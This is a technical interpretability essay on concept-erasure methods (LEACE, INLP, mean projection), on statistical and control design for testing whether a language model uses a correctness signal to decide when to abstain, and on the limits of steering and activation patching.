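The weights w are those of the best least-squares probe, so LEACE computes that probe's score and subtracts it along c, the direction that joins the class means. Plain projection computes the same kind of score but subtracts it along w, which generally leaves the class means unequal. If the hidden states have zero mean, equal variance in every direction and no correlations, w and c point the same way and the two erasers are identical. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that, under these conditions, deleting a single concept direction is a special case of LEACE.

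LEACE also works for numerical labels such as output confidence, although the guarantee then covers only probes trained with squared error. It removes directions completely, even when they are only weakly related to the label. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an example in which small covariances with a set of labels are enough for LEACE to erase the entire representation. Erasing a single confidence score removes at most one direction, but erasing dozens of labels at once could remove much more than the experimenter intended.

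LEACE can also be unstable. It measures the signal along one direction and subtracts along another, which can make hidden states longer. When Belrose and colleagues applied it at every layer, the hidden states of some models grew until the computation broke down. They fixed this by blending LEACE with a perpendicular projection, such as mean projection, whenever the total variance would otherwise increase. The blend still makes the class means equal.

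### An example in two dimensions

In a simple example, hidden states have only two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. Right and wrong answers are equally common, and their hidden states have means (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Within each group, the coordinates follow a normal distribution in which each has variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8. We can think of x₂ as question length and x₁ as a correctness signal contaminated by it.

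On its own, x₂ carries no information about correctness, because its distribution is the same in both groups. But a probe can use x₂ to subtract the contamination from x₁. The best weights are proportional to (1, −0.8). The resulting score, x₁ − 0.8x₂, has group means 2 apart and a standard deviation of 0.6 within each group, which gives an AUROC of about 0.99.

The table shows how each eraser changes the hidden state and what two hypothetical later layers then receive. Layer A reads the clean correctness signal, x₁ − 0.8x₂. Layer B reads only question length, x₂.

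| Eraser | (x₁, x₂) becomes | Best AUROC left | Layer A receives | Layer B receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (x₁, x₂) | 0.99 | x₁ − 0.8x₂ | x₂ |
| Projection along the probe | (0.39x₁ + 0.49x₂, 0.49x₁ + 0.61x₂) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.49x₁ + 0.61x₂ |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean projection | (0, x₂) | 0.5 | −0.8x₂ | x₂ |
| LEACE | (0.8x₂, x₂) | 0.5 | 0 | x₂ |

Projection along the probe's weights fails to remove the signal, leaving an AUROC of about 0.75. It also changes what layer B receives from question length, which had nothing to do with correctness, to a mixture that separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75.

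Suppose the model uses layer B to decide how long its reply should be. After the projection, replies to questions it gets right will differ in length from replies to questions it gets wrong. A tester might wrongly conclude that the model had been using correctness to set the length of its replies. The information control may not reveal this mistake, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions will seldom mix correctness into question length.

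INLP's second round removes the remaining signal along with everything else. Layer B then loses all information about question length, so the model's replies change for a reason unrelated to correctness. This example is extreme because it has only two dimensions, but Elazar and colleagues did something nearly as extreme when they removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional representations.

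LEACE removes the correctness signal from layer A and leaves layer B untouched. This is what a tester would want, because only a model that used correctness would behave differently. Mean projection also does both, but it leaves layer A with −0.8x₂, so the layer's input, which did not vary with question length before, now varies only with question length. This could change the model's behaviour beyond the effect of losing the correctness signal. The average squared change to the hidden state is 2 for mean projection and 1.36 for LEACE.

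### BERT again, with smaller erasers

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiments with all three methods. They covered only grammatical role and the two versions of part of speech, because the data for the other properties were not available. Intact BERT again predicted 94.12 per cent of the visible words. For the information control, the last column gives the accuracy after random removal minus the accuracy after erasure.

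| Property | Eraser | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure, % | Accuracy after random removal, % | Extra loss, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | INLP | 779 | 8.74 | 4.67 | −4.07 |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.49 | 93.98 | 14.49 |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.82 | 93.71 | 6.89 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | INLP | 765 | 14.60 | 4.86 | −9.74 |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.39 | 93.85 | 28.46 |
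| | LEACE | 45 | 70.96 | 94.01 | 23.05 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | INLP | 240 | 72.95 | 90.21 | 17.26 |
| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.87 | 94.05 | 7.18 |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.18 | 93.95 | 3.77 |

For two of the three properties, grammatical role and the finer parts of speech, removing random directions harmed BERT more than INLP did, so by the rules of the test INLP provides no evidence that BERT uses them. Mean projection and LEACE provide evidence for all three properties, since removing 12 to 45 random directions barely affects BERT. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found the same pattern when they hid the words.

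INLP failed the control partly because the control removed more of the hidden state than INLP did. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues matched the number of directions, but INLP's directions overlapped. For grammatical role with hidden words, 738 INLP directions reduced the rank of the data (the number of independent dimensions) by only 425. Random directions hardly ever overlap like this, so removing 779 of them from a 768-dimensional space leaves essentially nothing. A fairer control would match the reduction in rank. Even so, INLP is a poor way to test for one property when it removes more than half of the hidden state.

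The smaller erasers, mean projection and LEACE, also did better than INLP on the selectivity control. After Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the true labels and retrained the final step, accuracy with either of them reached 96.6 to 96.8 per cent on every property. With INLP it reached 87.1 per cent for grammatical role, 92.2 for the finer parts of speech and 96.6 for the coarser ones.

These figures come from single runs on one small model. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also failed to reproduce Elazar and colleagues' finding that, for the finer parts of speech, accuracy was 56.5 per cent after random removal but only 12.3 per cent after INLP. The results probably differed because INLP removed 765 directions in the repeat and 585 in the original, which Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute to random factors such as the probes' starting weights. Results are hard to compare between laboratories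 when the number of directions removed depends on chance.

They describe mean projection and LEACE as performing comparably and recommend trying mean projection first because it is simpler. But for grammatical role and the coarser parts of speech, the extra loss under mean projection is about twice that under LEACE. The choice of method therefore wouldn't change the conclusion about whether BERT uses the property, but it would change the estimate of how much BERT relies on it.

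Belrose and colleagues found a larger discrepancy when they erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models. They measured loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. For LLaMA 7B, LEACE raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older perpendicular method, equivalent to mean projection when there are two classes, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Belrose and colleagues infer that the older method damaged other useful features and would have overstated the model's reliance on parts of speech.

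The choice of eraser can change which layer of a model appears to use a property. Belrose and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment, erasing information about 18 parts of speech from one layer at a time. INLP had its greatest effect at layer 6, and even after it reduced the rank by 360, a probe could still predict the part of speech better than chance. LEACE reduced the rank by only 17 and had its greatest effect at layer 11. A similar test for confidence could therefore identify a layer in the wrong half of the network.

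For a binary correctness label, mean projection and LEACE each remove one direction, so running both takes little effort. If they give different effect sizes, the LEACE estimate is usually better because LEACE makes the smaller edit. Other researchers have since erased answerability and correctness from newer models.

### What a successful erasure can leave behind

LEACE's guarantee holds only for the data used to fit it. On new questions the class means will differ slightly, and the fresh probe in the third step may detect the difference. In the BERT experiments of Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, a probe for grammatical role still scored 14.3 per cent after LEACE, compared with 11.4 for always guessing the most common class. Confidence studies often have much less data. Di Cicco's study had far fewer programming tasks than hidden-state dimensions. With so few examples, an eraser can fit its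 own data perfectly but work poorly on other tasks.

Erasing correctness across all questions can also leave it decodable within groups of questions. Ravfogel and colleagues noted in 2020 that gender could be undetectable across a whole set of biographies but still detectable among the nurses. He and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable in some conditions. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 geography questions correctly and 40 of 100 history questions. Two thirds of its right answers are then about geography, but only a quarter of its wrong ones. LEACE gives right and wrong answers the same mean hidden state overall. If they also had the same mean within each topic, the overall means could match only if geography and history had identical means, and then no linear probe could tell the topics apart. So if the topic is still linearly decodable after erasure, correctness must also be linearly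 decodable within at least one topic.

He et al. tested this on four image models and 85 pairs of facial attributes, and found such leakage in all four after LEACE. They propose a variant that makes the means equal within each group. By design, it leaves intact whatever the group itself reveals, such as that history questions are harder for this model. The variant is suitable for testing whether the model uses its uncertainty about a particular question, while ordinary LEACE is suitable if the tester counts the topic's difficulty as part of the signal. Either way, the tester should run the fresh probe on each topic separately as well as on all the questions together.

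None of the five erasers reliably blocks nonlinear probes. After 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy on gender fell from 100 per cent to 49.3 per cent, but a small neural network still reached 85.0 per cent. Belrose and colleagues suspect that blocking every nonlinear probe without badly damaging the hidden state is impractical unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. A language model's later layers are also nonlinear, so they may still use information that a linear probe misses. They may also recover the signal from tokens the eraser did not change.

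## Reading the result of a removal test

Suppose a tester puts 500 questions to a model before and after erasing a correctness signal. In this invented example, the intact model gets 250 of them wrong and 250 right when the prompt forbids declining. When the prompt allows it to decline, it abstains as follows:

| | Abstains on questions it would get wrong | Abstains on questions it would get right | Overall rate | Gap |
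|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 100 of 250 (40%) | 40 of 250 (16%) | 28% | 24 points |
| Signal erased | 70 of 250 (28%) | 70 of 250 (28%) | 28% | 0 points |

After the erasure, the model no longer abstains more often on the questions it would get wrong, as it would if it were using the signal to decide when to abstain. The overall abstention rate is 28 per cent in both rows, so a tester who looked only at the average would miss this change.

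The gap can also mislead when the overall abstention rate changes. An edit that halves both of the intact model's rates, to 20 and 8 per cent, cuts the gap from 24 points to 12, but the model is still two and a half times as likely to abstain on a question it would get wrong as on one it would get right. The tester should therefore report both rates along with the gap.

### Putting an interval on the change

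Because the same questions go to the model twice, the tester can compare its choices question by question. Let d be 1 if the model starts abstaining on a question after the erasure, −1 if it stops, and 0 if its choice stays the same. Then

shrinkage of the gap = (average d on questions it would get right) − (average d on questions it would get wrong)

standard error = √(s²ᵣ/nᵣ + s²𝓌/n𝓌)

Here nᵣ and n𝓌 are the numbers of questions in the two groups, and s² is the variance of d within each. Suppose that, among the questions it would get wrong, the model stops abstaining on 45 and starts abstaining on 15. Among the questions it would get right, suppose it stops on 15 and starts on 45. The averages of d are −0.12 and 0.12, and both variances are 60/250 − 0.12² = 0.2256. The standard error is 4.25 points, so the 95 per cent interval for the shrinkage is 24 ± 8.3, or about 16 to 32 points. Treating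 the four abstention rates as independent samples would give a wider interval, 24 ± 10.9.

The same calculation shows how large an effect a null result rules out. Suppose the erasure had instead left 97 abstentions on questions the model would get wrong and 42 on those it would get right, with the model changing its choice on 27 questions in the first group and 22 in the second. The gap would then shrink by 2 points, with an interval from −3.5 to 7.5. This result would exclude a loss of more than about 7.5 of the original 24 points, but it wouldn't show that the erasure had no effect. With 50 questions and the same proportions, the tester could exclude only a loss of more than 19 points.

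The tester should compare the upper end of this interval, not just the estimate, with the smaller threshold in the written prediction. If that threshold was 5 points, the 500-question result is inconclusive. A conclusive result would require about 1,700 questions if the proportions stayed the same.

The prediction also concerned shrinkage beyond what random directions cause. To estimate this extra shrinkage, the tester can replace the intact model's choice, which is subtracted when calculating d, with the share of random removals after which the model abstained on that question. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

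### When the behaviour does not change

A narrow interval around zero shows that this edit had little effect. The model may still use the signal in a form or at a location that the edit did not affect.

The eraser may have left nonlinear traces. To check, the tester can train a small neural network on the edited hidden states and test it on new questions. If the network still separates right answers from wrong ones, the null result applies only to information that a linear probe could read.

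Later layers may also rebuild the signal. Elazar and colleagues erased information about the 12 parts of speech from one layer of BERT at a time and trained new probes on every layer after it. When the word was visible in the input, erasing from any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points, while erasing from the later layers lowered it by 17 to 46 points. When they hid the word and erased from layer 2, the later probes reached only 33 to 42 per cent accuracy, against 32 per cent for always guessing the most common class. The later layers probably rebuilt more of the signal when the word was visible because they could infer much about its part of speech from the word itself.

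A removed signal is especially likely to return in confidence tests, because testers often edit only the last token of the prompt. If the question names an obscure village, the next layer can read that name again from the earlier tokens and restore the signal. Training a new probe at the edited position in each later layer will show whether this happens. If it does, the tester can also erase the signal from the question's tokens, or from every later layer, and remove random directions at the same places for comparison.

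The tester may also have edited the wrong layer or position. In BERT, probes could read a word's part of speech from every layer when the word was visible, but erasing that information did the most harm at layer 11. When the word was hidden, the effect was largest around layer 3 and at layer 12. A crude check is activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. If replacing the entire hidden state at the chosen layer and position with one from an unrelated question doesn't change whether the model abstains, erasing one signal there is very unlikely to change it.

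### Self-repair

Even when the signal stays erased, other parts of the model can make up for its loss. Most of the evidence for this self-repair comes from experiments that ablate whole components. The components are usually attention heads, which copy information between tokens, or MLPs, small networks that process each token separately.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) of the most likely next word. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the experimenter ablates the layer and lets later layers respond. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large,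 since ablating a layer should also harm the later layers that depend on it.

When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. In some cases another attention layer increased its contribution. Late MLPs, which normally reduce the logit of the most likely word, also reduced it less. Earlier researchers had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but this model had been trained without it. McGrath and colleagues warned against concluding that a component is unimportant because ablating it has little effect.

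Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing with single attention heads, on ordinary text and in several model families. They measured it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right word's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Possibly 30 per cent of the repair came from LayerNorm, a step that rescales the hidden state to a standard size. Ablating a head tends to shrink the hidden state, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

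Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. Their task is close to a confidence test, because four instruction-tuned models had to judge whether statements were true. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the verdict. For each statement they also had a version with the opposite truth value, and they set these core neurons to

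a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

where m is the midpoint between a neuron's values on the two versions and Δ is the other version's value minus the original's. At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value, at 0 it carries no information about which version the model is reading, and at −1 it takes the value from the other version.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later neuron or direction contributed to the verdict as they lowered λ. The contributions changed linearly, whereas a backup that switches on only when needed would contribute nothing until the signal was weak enough and then jump. For 68 of the 81 directions they tested, the slope was reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were "counterweights" that opposed the core neurons. One counterweight in Gemma-2-9B reduced the verdict margin by 2.1 in the intact model and raised it by 3.9 after a large enough reversal of the core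 signal. On this account, an ablation removes a signal that the counterweight was already opposing, rather than recruiting a backup.

The lines also predicted the results at two intermediate doses not used to fit them, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. This supports a smooth response only between the neurons' natural values. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because the model's weights tied them to words for true and false, so the share of counterweights is weak evidence about the rest of the network. They attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they audited to rescaling, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30 per cent, though the two studies used different models and measures.

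Similar opposition appears between neighbouring layers during ordinary use. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The reversal grew roughly in proportion to the previous layer's contribution. When they removed that contribution, the next layer could push in the direction of what was missing. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, yet it has well-documented backup heads, so the pattern can't explain all self-repair.

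Researchers can also check for compensation by removing components together with their backups. To complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small relies partly on three heads that write "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing these heads lowers the logit margin between the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with eight backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

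To find such backups, Gong and colleagues ablate each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the three main heads, and look for heads whose effect has grown. This identified the eight backups with an AUROC of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. Someone testing a confidence signal could likewise ablate each head before and after erasing the signal, and look for heads whose effect on the abstention gap has grown a lot. Ablating those heads along with the signal would show how much they had masked the effect of erasing the signal alone.

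None of these five studies erased a property from the whole hidden state, so they don't show how much self-repair to expect in a confidence test. But they give a reason to erase a quarter, a half and three quarters of the signal as well as all of it. If compensation hides most of the effect, a small but steady trend across the four levels of erasure will be more convincing than one small difference.

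### Positive controls

A null result also needs a working positive control. *Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026) provides an example from research on empathy rather than confidence. Probes on three models could decode two aspects of empathy: understanding what someone is going through and responding with warmth. Jisun added the direction for each aspect to the hidden states in some runs and ablated it in others. Two language models and a trained classifier then scored the replies.

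Before interpreting any flat result, Jisun checked whether the scorers could distinguish replies to emotional prompts from replies to neutral ones. All three scorers separated them easily on warmth in every model. They were much less consistent on understanding, and the classifier's scores showed no difference between Qwen's two sets of replies. Jisun then wrote 16 pairs of replies that matched in warmth but differed in how specifically they showed understanding. The classifier scored the more understanding reply higher in 11 of the 16 pairs, which could easily be chance (p = 0.16). Adding the understanding direction had left the classifier's understanding scores flat, but because the classifier failed this control, Jisun calls the effect "unmeasurable" instead of absent.

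The warmth results support a firmer conclusion. In Gemma, adding the warmth direction raised the classifier's score by 0.05, only 4 per cent of the difference between replies to emotional and neutral prompts, and tripling the strength didn't increase the gain. In Qwen, the same classifier's score rose by 0.29, or 26 per cent of the difference, so the classifier can detect a moderate effect of this kind. The Gemma result is therefore good evidence that the effect there is small.

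The control has to resemble the effect the tester is looking for. Prompting the model to decline whenever it is unsure could show that the measure of abstention works, but not that erasing a direction can change abstention. A closer control would erase, at the same layer and position, the direction that separates hidden states before an abstention from those before an answer. If erasing that direction also leaves abstention unchanged, a null result for the correctness signal does not show whether the model uses that signal.

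In the earlier BERT experiment, erasing parts of speech harmed the model, which served as such a control for the null result on phrase boundaries. It showed that the procedure could detect use at the last layer. The comparison is imperfect because erasing parts of speech required removing many more directions than erasing phrase boundaries did.

A working control doesn't make up for a small sample. Most of Jisun's ablations used 15 prompts, which could reveal only changes of about one point or more on a seven-point scale, so Jisun claims only that these ablations had no large effect. With 50 prompts, the smallest detectable change would be about 0.16 points. Promising early effects also shrank as the sample grew. One fell from 1.38 points with 8 prompts to 0.62 with 50, and at that point the true effect could have been zero.

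### When the behaviour changes

If erasing the signal shrinks the gap, the tester has to rule out general damage to the model. The usual control is to remove the same number of random directions, but this is often too weak. Suppose a model's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions and the correctness direction carries 1 per cent of their variance. An average direction carries about 0.02 per cent, so removing it disturbs the hidden states far less.

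In Jisun's study, adding the understanding direction changed the replies heavily, while adding random directions barely changed them. But Jisun had scaled each direction by how much the hidden states normally vary along it, which made the random additions smaller. Random additions of equal length changed the replies about as much as the understanding direction did. The understanding direction still raised Qwen's warmth score by more than any of the 12 equal-length random directions changed it.

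For an erasure, the control should match both the reduction in rank and the average squared change to the hidden states. The tester can draw candidate directions from those along which the hidden states vary most, then keep the ones whose removal changes the hidden states about as much as removing the signal does. If removing the signal has a larger effect than all k random removals, the p-value is 1/(k + 1). The p-value therefore cannot fall below 0.077 with 12 control directions, and reaching 0.05 takes 19.

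Controls can also match the original removal in the damage they do. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth and in how much removing them harmed the task and changed the output. When they removed these sets instead, their method identified the backup heads no better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.40. The original result therefore depended on which heads were removed, not just on how much the removal disrupted the model.

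Checks on unrelated tasks can expose damage that random controls miss. The tester should compare the intact and edited models on arithmetic, grammar or ordinary text prediction, and read some of the replies. For example, adding the understanding direction at one strength made Gemma repeat itself, which lowered the warmth score. This would have made the warmth direction look 0.35 points better than the understanding direction. At half that strength, the text was still coherent and the difference was −0.01.

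Subtler side effects, such as shorter replies, can also mislead a grader. Ablating the understanding direction in Gemma shortened its replies from about 100 words to 66, and the understanding score GPT-4o gave them fell by 0.40. But GPT-4o tended to score longer replies higher, and after Jisun adjusted for length and prompt, the fall was only 0.13, which could be chance. The classifier's score fell by about 0.20 with or without the adjustment. An erasure that shortens replies could similarly remove hedges just because hedges often come at the end.

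The edit may also have removed information that correlates with correctness, such as the topic or how obscure the subject is. Erasing random directions doesn't test for this, because they seldom carry that information. The tester can instead erase only the suspected correlate. If erasing topic shrinks the gap as much as erasing correctness does, the model may be abstaining based on the topic rather than on whether the particular answer is wrong.

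Finally, the edited hidden states may be unlike any the model normally encounters. Rushing and Nanda found that replacing one head's output with zeros could raise the right word's logit solely because of the rescaling, even where the head had been helping. Replacing it with an output from other text disturbed the rescaling less. Erasing correctness gives every question a similar, middling score, which may be unusual in combination with the rest of the hidden state even if the score itself is not. For example, the state might still represent an obscure village but no longer any sign of difficulty.

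To check whether the edit produced unnatural hidden states, the tester can measure how far each edited state lies from its nearest natural neighbours and compare this with the usual distance between natural states. The tester can also set the signal to its value on a similar question that the model gets right, as Ahmad and colleagues did with true and false versions of a statement. If this natural value also changes abstention in the expected direction, unnatural hidden states are a less likely explanation for the result of the removal test.

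### What each result permits

The table gives the conclusions for abstention. Each holds only for the prompt, layers and positions in the test.

| Result of erasing the signal | Result of the checks | Conclusion permitted |
|---|---|---|
| The gap shrinks more than under matched random removals | Unrelated tasks hold up, edited states look natural, and erasing likely correlates has less effect | The model uses the signal to decide when to abstain |
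| The gap shrinks more than under matched random removals | Erasing topic or obscurity has the same effect | The model uses information that correctness shares with topic or obscurity |
| The gap shrinks more than under matched random removals | Unrelated tasks suffer or replies become garbled | The cause may be general damage, and a smaller edit is needed |
| The gap shrinks, but no more than under matched random removals | – | There is no evidence of use |
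| Both abstention rates shift by about the same number of points | The gap stays the same | The edit changed how often the model abstains, with no evidence that the signal determines where |
| The gap grows | Random removals don't have this effect | The edit removed something that worked against selective abstention, and the prediction failed |
| The gap barely changes | The positive control fails, or the interval includes large effects | The test says nothing either way |
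| The gap barely changes | The positive control works, but later probes recover the signal or other heads compensate | The model can do without the signal at this place, but may use it elsewhere or in another form |
| The gap barely changes | The positive control works, the interval is narrow, and the checks find no recovery or compensation | Any use of the signal for abstention is probably smaller than the upper end of the interval |

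## Why pushing along a direction does not show that the model uses it

A removal test needs many controls, and researchers often run a simpler experiment instead. They find a direction v that predicts a behaviour, add it to the hidden states with some strength α, and check whether the behaviour changes. This is steering:

h′ = h + αv

Steering shows that the model responds when an experimenter pushes its hidden states along v. It doesn't show that the natural variation along v from question to question affects the model's behavior. To test that, the experimenter has to remove this variation, for example by setting the value along v to its average across questions for every question.

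We can ask three separate questions about a direction: whether it predicts a behaviour, whether adding it changes the behaviour, and whether removing its natural variation changes the behaviour. Each row of the table describes an invented model for which these questions do not all have the same answer. Each model gives right and wrong answers equally often, and "the value" is how far the hidden state extends along v.

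| The model | Does v predict wrong answers? | Does adding v change abstention? | Does removing its variation change abstention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value is 1 for wrong answers and −1 for right ones, but no later layer reads it | yes | no | no |
| The value is 1 for wrong answers and −1 for right ones. A value above 10 would make the model abstain, but no real question produces one | yes | yes, with a push of 12 | no |
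| The value is always 0. A value above 5 would make the model abstain | no | yes, with a push of 6 | no |
| The value is 3 for wrong answers and −3 for right ones, and the model abstains when it is above 0 | yes | no, with a push of 2 | yes |
| The value is question length, which a later layer subtracts from a correctness signal that length has contaminated | no | yes | yes |
| The value is 3 or −3 regardless of correctness. The model abstains when its sign matches that of a second value, which happens only for wrong answers | no | no, with a push of 2 | yes |

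The model with a boundary at 10 is the most likely to mislead. On real questions its signal never exceeds 1, and setting the signal to 0 changes nothing. But an experimenter could easily conclude that the model abstains because of this signal, since the probe is perfect and a push of 12 makes the model abstain on every question. That push was six times the natural difference between right and wrong answers. Steering studies would be easier to judge if they always reported strength as a multiple of this difference.

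A weak steering effect is also poor evidence that the model doesn't use a direction. If the natural values are 3 and −3 and the boundary is at 0, a push of 2 leaves every question on the same side, even though the model depends entirely on the signal. The row on question length describes layer A from the two-dimensional erasure example, where length alone predicts nothing, but deleting it would lower the AUROC of the layer's score from 0.99 to about 0.92.

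### Activation patching and its illusion

Activation patching avoids oversized pushes by using values that the model produced. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. The experimenter runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces that component's activations with the stored ones. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

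The experimenter can also copy only the value along one direction, from run A into run B:

h′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

In the model with a boundary at 10, patching would replace 1 with −1 and correctly show no effect, so it is a stricter test than steering. But everything except the value along v still comes from run B, and the model may never produce that combination by itself.

Makelov and colleagues show what can go wrong with a tiny network that takes a number x and returns it unchanged:

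h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit varies with x, but the output does not depend on it. The second unit would affect the output but is always 0, so it is called dormant. Only the third carries x to the output. Now suppose an experimenter patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The value along this direction differs between the runs only because the first unit differs, but the patch adds 2 to each of the first two units. The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for x = 5, but the patch produced it through the second unit, which is always 0 in normal runs.

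Removing a direction can mislead in the same way. Projecting (1, 1, 0)/√2 out of the hidden state gives (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output is then 0 for every x. An experimenter would wrongly conclude that the first two units had been carrying the number. Mean projection and LEACE avoid this version of the problem. For two classes, they subtract only along the difference between the class means, and a dormant unit has the same mean in both classes, so they do not change it.

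Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in a real model, GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that encodes which name came first. DAS trains a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. They searched in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

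| What they patched | MLP, % | Residual stream, % |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The same direction without the part that has no effect downstream | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| All activations at that location | −8 | 123.6 |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared once they dropped the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output. Replacing all of the MLP's activations even slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. Every part of the residual stream affects some later layer, so there they dropped the part that doesn't affect the three heads that copy the name. The three patches had similar effects in the residual stream. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so DAS can find an effective direction in a layer that has learned nothing.

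Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They pointed out that the toy network's third unit, which everyone agrees carries x, also fails the test of dropping the ineffective part of a direction. The unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the second part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. So losing most of the effect in this way doesn't prove that the original direction was spurious. Hidden states normally vary in directions that don't affect later layers, and a faithful direction may include some of that variation.

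Wu and colleagues also objected to Makelov and colleagues' experiments. The MLP patch that scored 46.7 per cent made GPT-2 choose the other name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that moving the model nearly halfway is a lot for one component, since three such components could change its answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, they trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction may encode little more than "return the other answer" and would probably not work on other facts.

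The objection about the toy network is correct, but it doesn't affect the comparison with patching the whole MLP, which is the better evidence. If the layer had been passing on the order of the names, replacing all its activations should have moved the model towards the other name. The two groups agree on the main measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and found that patching changed the answer about 4 per cent of the time in the MLP and 70 per cent in the residual stream. They would call a dormant pathway "latent causal structure", and finding one does show something about what the network could do, but the model isn't using the pathway, because it doesn't affect the model's ordinary answers.

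Other intervention methods share this problem with DAS. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push hidden states away from those the model naturally produces. This is sometimes harmless, but in synthetic examples it activated hidden pathways whose effects appeared to confirm the experimenter's hypothesis.

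### A perfect detector that steers the wrong way

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) compared directions that detect a behaviour with a direction that produces it. They worked mainly with the instruction-tuned Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model with 2,304-dimensional hidden states. They asked it about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. The model made up answers to about 70 per cent of the questions about invented things.

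From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe at the last prompt token separated invented from real things with an AUROC of 1.000, as did the difference between the two mean hidden states. Pushing the model along this difference made it decline less and make up more answers. If the model were declining because of this difference, one would expect the push to make it decline more.

Galeone and colleagues also built two directions from the model's output matrix, which has a row of weights for each token. Pushing the final hidden state along a token's row makes that token more likely. For each direction, they averaged the rows for words that typically open one kind of reply and subtracted the average for words that typically open the opposite kind.

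| Direction | Words it promotes | Words it opposes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | I, Unfortunately, There, It, This | The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1 |
| Refusal | No, cannot, doesn't, I | The, Yes, is, It |

The cosine between the detection and refusal directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The cosine between the mean difference and the refusal direction was −0.06. Two unrelated directions in a space this large typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. Across four models from three families, the cosine between the two word-based directions ranged from 0.12 to 0.20.

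For contrast, they studied the code fences that Gemma always put around JSON output. The direction from the fence token to the opening brace distinguished fenced from clean output, and adding it at layers 20 to 25 removed every fence. None of 100 random directions did.

They conclude that detecting an invented thing and acting on it are separate faculties in these models. The angle is poor evidence for this. The mean difference and the word-based detection direction both separate invented from real things almost perfectly, yet the cosine between them is only 0.11. The same reasoning would imply that the model has two separate faculties for detection. In 2,304 dimensions, many nearly perpendicular directions can separate two groups of 50 questions.

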